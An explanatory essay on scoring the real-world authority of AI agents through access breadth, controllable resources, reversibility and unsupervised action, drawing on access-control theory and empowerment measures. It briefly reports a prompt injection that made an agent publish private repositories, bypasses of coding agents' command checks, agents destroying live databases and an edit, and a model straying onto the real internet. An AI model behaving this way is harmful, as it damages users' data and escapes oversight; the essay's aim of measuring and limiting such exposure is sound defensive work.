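# Composite indices for scoring the real-world authority held by AI systems

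## What it means for an AI system to hold authority

Companies and private users now let AI systems read their records, change their software, send messages and spend money, often without anyone approving each step. Authority here means the actions with real-world effects that a system is both permitted and able to take. A composite index combines several measures into one number using a stated rule. For example, the United Nations calculates its Human Development Index from figures on life expectancy, schooling and income. An index of AI authority would score the authority that AI systems hold in actual use, and its maintainers would recalculate it periodically to track changes.

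The index would have four components. Breadth of access is the range of systems, data and kinds of action that an AI system can reach. Controllable resources are the money, computing power, data, credentials and other assets it can use or commit. Reversibility is how much of an action's effect people could still undo within a stated time and at a stated cost. The rate of unsupervised action is how often the system does something that takes effect before anyone has had a real chance to stop it. Whether these belong in one number depends first on what they are supposed to measure, and it is easy to measure one of several related concepts by mistake instead of authority.

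### An agent at work

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system "equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A tool is ordinary software that the model can trigger by writing a request in an agreed format. A surrounding program reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request, and so on until the task is finished. Each use of a tool, such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment, is a tool call.

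*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an ordinary deployment. A programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a site that stores software in collections called repositories, and asks it to summarise one repository's open issues (bug reports and requests). The assistant reaches GitHub with an access token, which works like a password and carries a set of permissions. Each permission authorises one operation on a particular resource, such as reading a repository's issues or changing its code. If the programmer has used the older, broader kind of token, the assistant can call about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can access. The task needs two read-only tools on one repository.

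A modest request does not narrow the permissions of the access token, so the programmer has to limit them separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places to do this: which tools the model can see, whether a tool is needed at the current step, the recipient, amount or file path in a given call, how much data comes back, and what a subordinate agent inherits. Most of these limits are finer than a list of tools. An agent allowed to email any recipient can send a note to a colleague or the customer list to a stranger, and its list of permissions is the same in either case.

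### From permission to authority

Computer scientists who work on access control have long distinguished permission from authority. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2011) defines a program's permissions as what it may do to the objects it can reach directly, and its authority as the effects it can cause either directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. Suppose that a program called Bob has no permission to write to a password file, but another called Alice does, and Alice writes whatever text Bob sends to the file. Bob then has authority to write to the file. The computer scientist Alan Karp gives a more everyday example in an online discussion that Nicol (2026) started in *Permity*. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a site's home page, so someone who reviewed only permissions would consider it a safe place for secrets,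 but any visitor who requests the page sees what is in the file. Karp adds that a program's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, because another program it deals with has changed its behaviour.

In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) write, "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." Their unit of authority is the effect, which they record as an action on a resource, with its recipients and size where these apply. Some effects occur through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it.

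Authority is harder to measure than permissions are to count. The exact set of effects that a program could eventually cause depends on how every program along the way behaves. Miller considers that set intractable to compute and uses upper bounds instead. To find the crudest bound, an assessor follows every path through the network of permissions and assumes the worst at each step. The assessor can find a tighter bound by accounting for programs whose behaviour somebody has checked, such as a payment service that blocks any transfer above a limit. Both bounds include every effect the program could cause, but the crude one may also include many that it could not. Any score of authority will therefore rest on an estimate, and two assessors who choose different bounds will score the same deployment differently.

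Lawyers and managers use "authority" in another sense. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, take it to mean the legitimate right to act. In that sense the GitHub assistant has no authority over the programmer's other repositories, because nobody meant to give it access to them. The security sense suits an index better, because what can happen to those repositories depends on the token, whatever anyone intended. An action is therefore "permitted" if the controls in place allow it. Bucci and Lu come close to conceding this when they note that systems without such controls act to the limits of what they can do.

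### Capability, autonomy, power and influence

Capability is what a model can do in a test. Authority requires a little capability, because a permission that the system cannot use has no effect, but the two can differ widely. In early 2026, Anthropic compared a test result with its own usage records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 99.9% of stretches of work ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that these figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how difficult a task is for a person and the other measures how long the agent ran. It still concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more latitude than they exercise in practice. A capability score would not measure changes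 in the latitude they exercise.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without its user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat it as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs in the background all day without supervision, it is highly autonomous, but it can affect almost nothing.

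Power is the range of outcomes a system could bring about, whether or not anyone permits them. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* defines authority as the intersection of power and permission. An agent skilled enough to break into a payroll system therefore has power over the payroll but no authority there. Influence is the set of effects that occur because people follow a system's advice.

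Three cases are somewhat hard to classify under these definitions. The first is a highly capable model with no tools, which only answers questions in a chat window. It has no authority, however well it scores on tests, although it may have considerable influence over the people who read its answers. If an engineer writes a program that runs the model's answers as commands, that program is a tool, and the model's authority then extends to whatever the commands can reach.

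The second case is a ten-line script that transfers the whole balance of a bank account when somebody starts it. The script has no capability worth testing and can do only one thing, yet it has complete authority over that account. Authority therefore doesn't depend on intelligence, and a system with few possible actions can still have a lot of it. The script is not an AI system, so an index of AI systems would not include it, but an agent with permission to start it has the authority to empty the account, by the same reasoning that gives Karp's visitor a view of the file.

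An adviser whose recommendations are always accepted is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a system recommends which loans a bank should grant, and the loan officer has never disagreed. Bucci and Lu hold that advisory systems influence decisions, and that a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes the state of its environment. Miller's example suggests the opposite conclusion, since the officer signs whatever the system proposes just as Alice writes whatever Bob sends. The acceptance rate can't resolve this disagreement, because a perfect record may only mean that the advice is good. A better test is whether the officer has a real chance to refuse. An officer who has time to read the file and the standing to say no makes the decision, and the system only influences it. But if the officer must sign hundreds of cases an hour with no file to read, the system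 effectively has authority over the loans. An index that counted only tool calls would score the system at zero in both cases, and a company could lower its score by having a clerk click "approve" before any money is paid out.

### Granted, exercisable and exercised authority

Even when authority is distinguished from related concepts, "how much authority does this agent hold?" can be answered in three ways. Granted authority is what the system is permitted to do. Exercisable authority is the part of this that it is able to do, and exercised authority is the part it actually does. A system may be permitted to do things it is unable to do, which Matt Rice, in the discussion that Nicol began, compares to a green light in front of a raised drawbridge. The obstacle may be in the system's surroundings or in the model. If the owner switches to a more capable model and keeps the same access token,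 exercisable authority can rise even though the permissions haven't changed.

The three can differ greatly, as the GitHub assistant shows. Suppose the programmer has ten repositories and the assistant can call each of its 40 tools on any of them, which makes 400 pairs of tool and repository. If three repositories are archived, the 16 writing tools fail in those three because GitHub keeps archived repositories read-only, so 48 of the pairs are useless. Summarising the issues uses two pairs, and repairing a broken build might use nine. The programmer could instead issue a narrow token that permits only reading in one active repository, which leaves 24 pairs.

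| Token and task | Granted | Exercisable | Exercised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token, summarising issues | 400 | 352 | 2 |
| Broad token, repairing a build | 400 | 352 | 9 |
| Narrow token, summarising issues | 24 | 24 | 2 |

A score of exercised authority more than quadruples when the assistant moves from the first task to the second, though nobody has granted it any new authority. The same score does not change when the programmer replaces the broad token with the narrow one, which removes 94 per cent of the grant. Wei and Xiong propose the Authority Footprint Ratio, the share of granted effects that the agent uses. In these examples, the ratio rises from 0.5 per cent to about 8 per cent when the narrow token replaces the broad one. The ratio is a useful sign of excess authority, but it cannot serve as a score of authority because it rose when authority was removed.

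Large unused grants of permissions were common well before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which people and programs used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held. They also cite a survey of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8 per cent of which had more privilege than they needed. A score that counts only exercised authority would miss nearly all of this excess, but auditors of financial firms take it into account. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes agents that checked customers' identities through tools with broad permissions. No tool had been misused, but it mattered to the audit that an agent could have done more than a single check required. The firm had to be able to show that the agent could not have exceeded its mandate.

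The auditors' concern is practical because an outsider can misuse an agent's authority even if the agent itself never would. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents as it works, and a stranger may have planted instructions in any of them. Parkinson and colleagues recount an attack on the arrangement described above, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. The narrow token would have prevented it. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company said they hijacked one of its internal AI tools along the way, as Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. Evidence that a model is well behaved is a poor guide to losses of this kind, whose possible size depends on what the tool could reach.

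For most purposes, then, an index should score exercisable authority, with granted authority as the cautious substitute where nobody can establish what the system is able to do. Three of the four components (breadth, resources and reversibility) describe what an agent could do at a given moment, even if it stays idle. The fourth, the rate of unsupervised action, comes from records of what the agent did over a period. An index that includes all four therefore mixes capacity with past activity, and an agent that has access to everything but has not yet used it will score low on the fourth component.

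### Why anyone wants one number

Organisations can describe authority without scoring it. Duet (2026), in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, presents the World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single record of what an agent may do in a given deployment, under what conditions and with whose oversight. The record belongs to the deployment and not to the model, so the same agent can have a different one in each workflow. The deployment is the right unit, but a firm with two thousand deployments then has two thousand records, each under revision. No manager could tell from reading them whether the firm's agents hold more authority than before. A number tracked over time would show the trend. Outside the firm, the same wish to see a trend motivates calls to measure human disempowerment, for which RAND, an American research organisation,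 has found no accepted metrics.

A numerical score also makes it possible to set a threshold, which a written description does not. A board can require its approval for any deployment that scores above a certain level, and a regulator or an insurer can impose duties at the same level. For this purpose, the score only has to rank deployments correctly near the threshold, because errors far above or below it don't change any decision.

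Comparing deployments also requires a way to weigh different kinds of authority against each other. Duet describes two agents that the startup Andon Labs put in charge of small businesses, Mona at a café in Stockholm and Luna at a shop in San Francisco, where they set prices, ordered stock, dealt with suppliers and hired staff. An auditor with one free week might need to decide whether to spend it on Mona or the GitHub assistant. Mona can commit a modest sum of money and offer people jobs, while the assistant can rewrite ten repositories but cannot hire anyone. If both scored 60 on some scale, the auditor would need a reason to believe that a café's supply budget and a set of write permissions can be meaningfully equal, and that reason would have to come from how the index measures and combines its components.

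## Breadth of access and resources under control

The café agent's supply budget is a resource, and the GitHub assistant's write permissions are a form of access, so they belong to different components of the index. Each component needs its own measure before anyone can judge whether the two are ever equal.

### Three measures of breadth

The simplest measure of breadth is the number of tools an agent can call. Whoever runs the agent can look this up, because the model needs a list of its tools to use them. But the count depends on how developers package their software. A developer could replace the GitHub assistant's 40 tools with a single tool that takes the name of the operation as an input. The count would fall from 40 to 1 without changing what the assistant can do.

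General-purpose tools cause a more serious problem, because each adds only 1 to the count however much it lets the agent do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes Desktop Commander, a package for controlling a personal computer, which includes a tool that runs any command the agent writes. A tool that controls a web browser is nearly as broad, since the agent can do most of what its user could do by hand on every site where the user is signed in.

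An assessor can try to correct for this by weighting each tool by what it can change. Another approach is to ignore tools and identify which systems the agent can reach, directly or through other systems. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes methods that draw a graph of permissions and define the scope of an action as every resource the subject can access within that graph. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an arrow in such a graph means that one party may access or influence another. For example, user A has an arrow to A's own calendar but not to user B's. An agent that serves both users can reach both calendars, and perhaps anyone who can influence the agent can reach them too.

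Three hypothetical agents show how much these measures can differ. A research agent has 200 tools that each look up one kind of figure in a public database. A browser agent has one tool, a web browser signed in to its user's email, calendar, bank, payroll service and code repository, and any change to the code automatically updates the company's website. A chat agent has eleven tools for reading a company's chat system and one for posting to it, but a release program carries out posts in one channel as commands to change the production servers and the customer database. Suppose the assessor gives a weight of 1 to a tool that reads, 5 to a narrow tool that changes something, and 50 to a general-purpose tool that can act.

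| Agent | Tools | Weighted count | Systems it can change directly | Directly or through others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Browser agent | 1 | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| Chat agent | 12 | 16 | 1 | 3 |

The weighted count still ranks the research agent first. Raising the weight of general-purpose tools above 200 would correct this ranking, but it would also give that weight to the same browser running on an empty test machine with no accounts signed in. What a general-purpose tool can change depends on the deployment, so nobody can set its weight from the tool's description alone.

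The reachable set handles both cases, but it counts a calendar and a payroll service as equal unless the assessor weights the systems, and it needs a separate tally of confidential data that an agent can read but not change. It can also grow without limit, because any agent on the open web has some conceivable path to almost everything. A workable rule would count a path only where the agent holds a valid login or a known program acts on what the agent writes. Even then, the path may not be usable in practice. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, which covers permissions that look reasonable one by one but add up to excessive reach across interacting agents, treats a positive finding as a reason to review the configuration, not as proof that anyone could carry out the whole sequence.

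*AuthorityLens* (2026) instead lists 599 outcomes, in areas that range from files and network operations to identity and software delivery, and identifies which participants in an agent system could jointly bring each one about. The study applied the list to 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. On this measure, a safeguard reduces authority only if it removes a route to an outcome or adds a participant whose cooperation the remaining routes require. Splitting one tool into forty does not change the measured authority. The study also found ways to bypass the command checks in Codex and OpenCode. The consequences of a bypass depended on whether a separate limit on the resource still applied. The weakness of the approach is that someone has to write the list, and any outcome they leave out is not scored.

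### What 177,436 tools show

Data on the tools that agents use in practice come mainly from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to software. An MCP server offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred. Adding entries from Smithery, a public registry, brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred entries, used a language model to discard entries that were not MCP servers, and kept only servers with clearly described tools. The final dataset has 19,388 servers and 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

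The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Labels that human experts gave to samples without seeing the model's answers matched its labels 81 per cent of the time. The model also labelled each server as narrow if it works in one constrained environment, such as a single company's service, or general-purpose if it gives access to something like the whole web. Agreement on these labels was lower, at 72 per cent.

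To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. In one survey question, workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and the answers yield a rating from 0 to 100. Stein called ratings below 50 low stakes, 50 to 75 medium and above 75 high. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, but finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern.

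This rating works rather poorly as a weight for breadth because it describes the occupation, not the tool. Tools in high-stakes occupations usually support the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Stein also warns that the absolute values have no meaning, so a rating of 80 does not indicate twice the consequence of a rating of 40.

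Stein estimated use from downloads, and the results differ sharply from a count of published tools. Action tools made up 36 per cent of the tools but 65 per cent of downloads, and general-purpose tools 14 per cent of the tools but 45 per cent of downloads. Over the 16 months, the action share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent and the general-purpose share from 41 to 50 per cent. Tools that could act accounted for 94 per cent of general-purpose downloads. A plain count of tools is therefore least informative about the kinds of access that were growing fastest.

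The total number of tools also rose, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Some of this growth probably occurred because programming became easier. The share of new servers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6 to 62 per cent over the same months. An index based on the number of tools would have recorded a 36-fold increase in breadth, even if no agent had gained new access.

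Payments are the clearest case of growing access to resources. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, reports 46 servers able to make payments in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later. Stein's paper reports 47 for the same month and 1,578 by February 2026. It grades payment tools 0 for no payment function, 1 for viewing payment information, 2 for creating a payment request, 3 for paying through a company such as Stripe, and 4 for paying directly, as with a cryptocurrency wallet. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where a payment may be impossible to reverse.

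Download figures are an imperfect measure of use. They record installations, so a tool that an agent calls a thousand times a day may appear once. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Each installation of a server with 30 tools therefore counts as 30 uses, even if the agent only ever calls one, so the packaging problem also affects the usage figures. On one of the two download registries, 13 servers accounted for 79 per cent of downloads, and misclassifying one of them could change the overall trend. Private tools and remotely hosted servers are missing, so the study gives a lower bound on what agents can do.

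### Affordances, permissions and context

A downloaded tool may have no login, have a login with few rights, or run where its actions hardly matter. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate these cases using the terms affordances, permissions and deployment context. Affordances are the resources and opportunities to affect the world that a system's environment offers it, such as an internet connection. Permissions authorise the system to use its abilities through those affordances. The deployment context is the environment together with the intended use.

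A system may be able to read posts on a social media site but have no permission to publish, or have permission to publish but no way of reaching the site. Exercisable authority requires access, permission and a model capable of the task. If the site's software rejects posts from the system's account, the system lacks the authority to publish. If the only barrier is an instruction in the model's prompt, the controls still allow publication, and an assessor should count the system as having that authority.

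How much an AI system's access matters depends on the context, even when the access itself is the same. Stix and colleagues compare a system that scans archival documents for the military with one that forms part of a military targeting system. The two share an environment and differ only in use, but they class only the targeting system as high-stakes. They reserve the term for contexts in which a malfunction would have severe effects and could spread before anyone had time to respond, and suggest critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. Their purpose is to prevent humans from losing control of AI, and they offer no score. The distinction suggests that an index should assign weights for stakes to each deployment, where an assessor can see what the reachable systems are for. An occupational rating can serve as a substitute when nothing else is known.

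### Measuring resources

Resources, unlike access, have to be measured by amount. That amount may be a stock, which is what is available at one moment, or a flow, which is what the system can use in a given time. An account balance is a stock, and a daily spending limit caps a flow. Similarly, an agent's computing power may be a fixed set of machines or an allowance of processor hours per day.

Suppose a purchasing agent pays from an account that holds $20,000, and the bank limits payments to $500 a day. If a manager checks the account once a week, the agent could spend at most $3,500 between checks. Doubling the balance would not change that figure, but doubling the daily limit would raise it to $7,000. If nobody checked for 60 days, the daily limit would allow $30,000 in payments, so the agent could spend the whole balance. In general, the amount exposed is the smaller of the total available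 and the rate limit multiplied by the time before somebody can step in. A score for resources therefore needs the balance, the limit and a stated period.

Typical use gives a much lower figure, $280 a week. This figure helps an operator notice unusual spending, but it measures the authority the agent has exercised, and a thief who took over the agent would not keep to its habits. The hard limit is a better basis for a score, provided that the agent can neither exceed nor raise it. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to spend no more than $500 does not meet this condition. Stix and colleagues note that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself, so its current allowance of computing power is a poor measure of what it controls.

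Converting different resources into one unit is harder. Money already has a unit, and computing power has a rental price, so an assessor can convert processor hours into dollars with little distortion. But the rental price may understate control over a large cluster that nobody else could rent at short notice.

Access to data is harder to measure in money. An agent that copies a customer list leaves the original in place, so the list isn't used up the way money is. The value of data also differs between the people affected. A set of medical records might sell for little but do great harm to the patients it describes. An assessor could use the expected loss from misuse as a common unit, but that requires estimating who would misuse the data and how, and the result would measure risk instead of authority. Counting records by sensitivity class is less ambitious but easier to check.

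Counting credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, is not useful because a credential's importance depends entirely on what it opens. One administrator's password may give more access than a thousand ordinary ones. Credentials fit better in the graph of access, as arrows to the systems they open. The resource component would then hold money and computing power, both in dollars, with data reported separately. This is less tidy than a single figure, but it avoids making up a dollar value for patients' records.

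### Power as a common unit

Researchers have tried to define a more general unit, the ability to bring things about. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another, and a goal as a function R that assigns a reward to every state. For each goal they find V\*, the most reward an agent could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. They then average over many goals:

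POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being in state s. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

Empowerment is an older measure that makes no reference to goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information an agent could send from its actions, through the environment, to its own later sensor readings. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce and observe within a chosen number of steps. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the agent works out how it could affect the world but need not act. This is close to the idea of exercisable authority.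 Klyubin and colleagues mention the money in a person's bank account as a familiar measure of available options.

A small example shows how both measures work. An agent makes one choice, which permanently settles on one of n outcomes. The reward for each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With one possible outcome, the agent gets 1/2 on average. With two, it can pick the better one, and the average rises to 2/3. In general, the average is n/(n + 1), while empowerment is log₂ n.

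| Possible outcomes | Turner's power | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 7.6 |

Both measures rise more slowly as options accumulate, which seems right for an agent that gains its two-hundredth look-up tool, but Turner's measure slows much more. Going from 4 outcomes to 200 adds about a quarter to Turner's measure and nearly quadruples empowerment. An index that used either formula would also adopt its assumption about how much additional access matters.

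Neither formula accounts for which outcomes are important. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the distribution of goals, and that a suitable distribution can give maximal power even to a state from which the agent can do nothing further. Empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface lets the person flip any of seven switches that are irrelevant to those goals. Each step offers eight choices, including doing nothing, so the interface scores 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Another interface lets the person achieve whichever goal they hold, but scores only about 3.7 bits. As with the research agent's 200 tools, the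 score rises with the number of options even when they don't help achieve a goal.

The problem also occurs outside contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with no useless options and ranked the states in each by empowerment and by a score derived from attainable goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58.

### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

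*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method that uses records of what agents did. The method converts the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers, then trains a small network to estimate how much an action reveals about what the agent will observe later. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values in simple puzzles, where the researchers could calculate those values.

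In the most relevant experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel before it could do its tasks. A version of GPT-4o with a short memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero, which is an artefact of the approximation. The method identified the moment when the agent's reach expanded, although nobody had marked logins as important in advance.

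The measure also produced some misleading scores. On one set of web tasks, a Qwen model left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its score even though it was failing the tasks. In a customer-service test, small models made invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages they received counted as influence over the environment. Song and colleagues also point out that the measure misses influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

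A more basic difficulty for an index of authority is that the method measures only the authority an agent exercises. It estimates effective empowerment, the influence of the actions an agent tends to choose, so it misses anything the agent could do but never tries. An operator cannot reasonably fill this gap by asking the agent to do something like empty an account.

Calculating the potential instead would require a model of everything the agent might do. With 40 tools and ten steps, there are about 10 quadrillion possible sequences, not counting the text in each call. That text also distorts the result. A choice between emptying an account and leaving it alone counts as one bit, while a ten-word note, with each word chosen freely from a list of a thousand, counts as about 100 bits if the agent can later read it back. If the agent never sees the effect of an action, the action adds nothing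 under Klyubin's definition, however much it affects other people.

Turner's measure does not require the agent to observe its effects, but it assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some sequence of choices would lead a player to pick the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the player has the power to win. Under this measure, an agent facing a login page would likewise have the power to guess the password on its first attempt.

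These measures are therefore more useful for checking an index than for computing one. They give a reason to expect diminishing returns from additional options, and a valid login should raise any sensible score. For a real deployment, a declared list of consequential outcomes, like the one in *AuthorityLens*, is a practical substitute for the distribution of goals and leaves out the switches that don't matter.

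### Where access and resources overlap

Access to a payment system counts toward both components because it adds a system to the agent's reach and puts money under its control. One decision by an administrator therefore raises two scores, and a formula that combines them can count the same access twice. The same happens with a customer database, which is both a system and a store of records, and with a cloud account, which is both a system and a supply of computing power.

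Assessors can reduce the overlap by recording different facts about the same grant. Under breadth, they would record that the agent can make payments and to whom, and under resources, how much it can pay. If the bank raises the daily limit from $500 to $5,000, only the resource score should change. If the agent gains a second payment service that draws on the same account under the same overall limit, only the breadth score should change.

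The access and resource scores will still tend to rise together, because an agent cannot commit money without access to a payment system. They also cannot be fully separated when an agent's access lets it change the amount of resources it controls. An agent that can edit its own spending limit has one more kind of action, but its resource score should also reflect the highest limit it could set, even if its current limit is lower.

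## Reversibility of permitted actions

Two agents with the same access and the same budget can still differ in how easily people could put right what they do. If one saves a draft payment and the other sends the money, a clerk can delete the draft in a second, but recovering the money may take weeks and may fail. A label of "reversible" or "irreversible" is too coarse for an index, because many repairs are partial and most cost something. An assessor can instead grade irreversibility as the share of an action's effect that remains after a stated time and a stated cost of repair:

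I(t, c) = the smallest share of the effect that any repair can leave, if it ends within time t of the action and costs at most c

A grade of 0 means people can undo the whole effect within those limits, and 1 means they can undo none of it.

Suppose a café's purchasing agent orders ten crates of the wrong coffee, and the manager notices the next day. The supplier charges $15 a crate for returns and takes two weeks to collect them.

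| Time allowed | $0 for repair | $60 for repair | $150 for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One month | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The same order can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the time and cost allowed for reversing it, so a grade is meaningless without those two limits. Allowing more time or a higher cost can only lower the grade, but starting the reversal late can raise it. If the supplier cancels orders free of charge within the first hour and the manager checks the order in that time, every cell in the table becomes 0.

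*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines a similar idea formally. An action is reversible within a budget k if the agent can return to the earlier state at a cost of at most k. In the paper's example of a shopping agent, every step costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. Undoing a placed order costs 3 before the item ships (cancel, search again, put it back in the cart) and 12 afterwards. These are best-case costs. The worst case has no upper limit, because the product may repeatedly become unavailable just as the agent adds it to the cart, forcing another search each time. A low best-case cost therefore shows only that a low-cost reversal may be possible. The paper's test also requires full restoration, whereas the graded version gives credit for returning four crates out of ten.

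Services could publish their own limits on undoing an action. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that runs on a language model, proposes that each call to an outside service return the terms for undoing it, such as a deadline. Some services might reverse an action but keep the payment. When one service calls others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole chain.

### Five hard cases

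Suppose an agent deletes a shop's database at six in the evening, and the last backup ran at midnight. An engineer restores the backup in two hours, but the shop has lost 18 hours of orders. Those orders are about 0.1 per cent of a database that goes back two years, yet they may include every order the shop still has to ship. An index therefore has to specify the unit in which it measures the effect, as well as the time and cost allowed for reversing it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Without any backup, people can sometimes redo the work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of editing. If the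 editors still have the footage, such a deletion might score close to 0 with a year and a large budget, but close to 1 on the release date.

A mail program may let the sender cancel a message for a short time. After that, nobody can unsend it, as Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *GoEX*. A second email can almost completely correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody's salary to a colleague. The tool call is the same in both cases, so the reversibility grade depends on the content of the message as well as the tool.

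Leaked information usually scores 1, regardless of time and cost. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in their most severe class even if the sender can delete the stored message. Passwords are an exception because a leaked password becomes useless once it is changed, although the change does not undo anything an intruder has already done.

A cryptocurrency transfer cannot be cancelled, and the owner normally recovers the coins only if the recipient returns them or an authority seizes them. Reimbursement from the employer's own funds should not count as a repair, because any theft would then be reversible for a company rich enough to pay. The repair budget should therefore be well below the value at stake, for instance 10 per cent of it. Under that limit the transfer scores 1, while a card payment that the bank will reverse for a small fee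 scores 0.

The last case is an agent that issues 10,000 mistaken refunds. If a clerk needs 12 minutes to reverse one and the limit is one week, each refund scores 0 by itself. Reversing them all takes 2,000 hours. Five clerks working 40 hours each can reverse only 1,000 in the week, leaving 9,000, so the batch scores 0.9. Averaging the individual scores would still give 0. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rates a sequence of actions by its least reversible step. That rule works for a chain with one irreversible step, but it would give 10,000 refunds the same rating as one. An assessor should grade the largest batch the agent could complete before anyone is likely to stop it.

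### Relative reachability

Another way to measure an action's effect is by the options it removes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed such a measure at DeepMind as a penalty that would teach AI agents to avoid needless damage. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the state of the world after the action, s₁, and the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing at that step, s₀.
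2. For every possible state s, find R(s₀; s) and R(s₁; s), the reachability of s from each of the two. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get there.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first to find the loss, and count any gain as zero.
4. Average the losses over all states.

In symbols, where |S| is the number of states:

d = (1/|S|) × sum over all s of max(R(s₀; s) − R(s₁; s), 0)

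An agent that can delete but not restore two files, A and B, has four possible states: both files exist, only A, only B, or neither. While both exist, the agent can reach all four. After it deletes A, it can reach only two ("only B" and "neither"), so the loss is 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both files, three states are out of reach and the loss is 0.75. If the agent could restore A from a backup, the loss from deleting A would be 0.

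A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can return to s₀, and would score 1 for deleting either one file or both. Krakovna and colleagues object that such a penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They tested both measures in a small simulated grid where an agent had to push a box out of its way. With the simpler penalty, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

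The measure can also account for time by multiplying reachability by a factor below 1 for each step needed. With a factor of 0.9, deleting A scores 0.475 without a backup and 0.0475 with one, because restoring A takes a step. The measure does not account for anything else that restoration requires, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. The exact calculation is feasible only in very small worlds.

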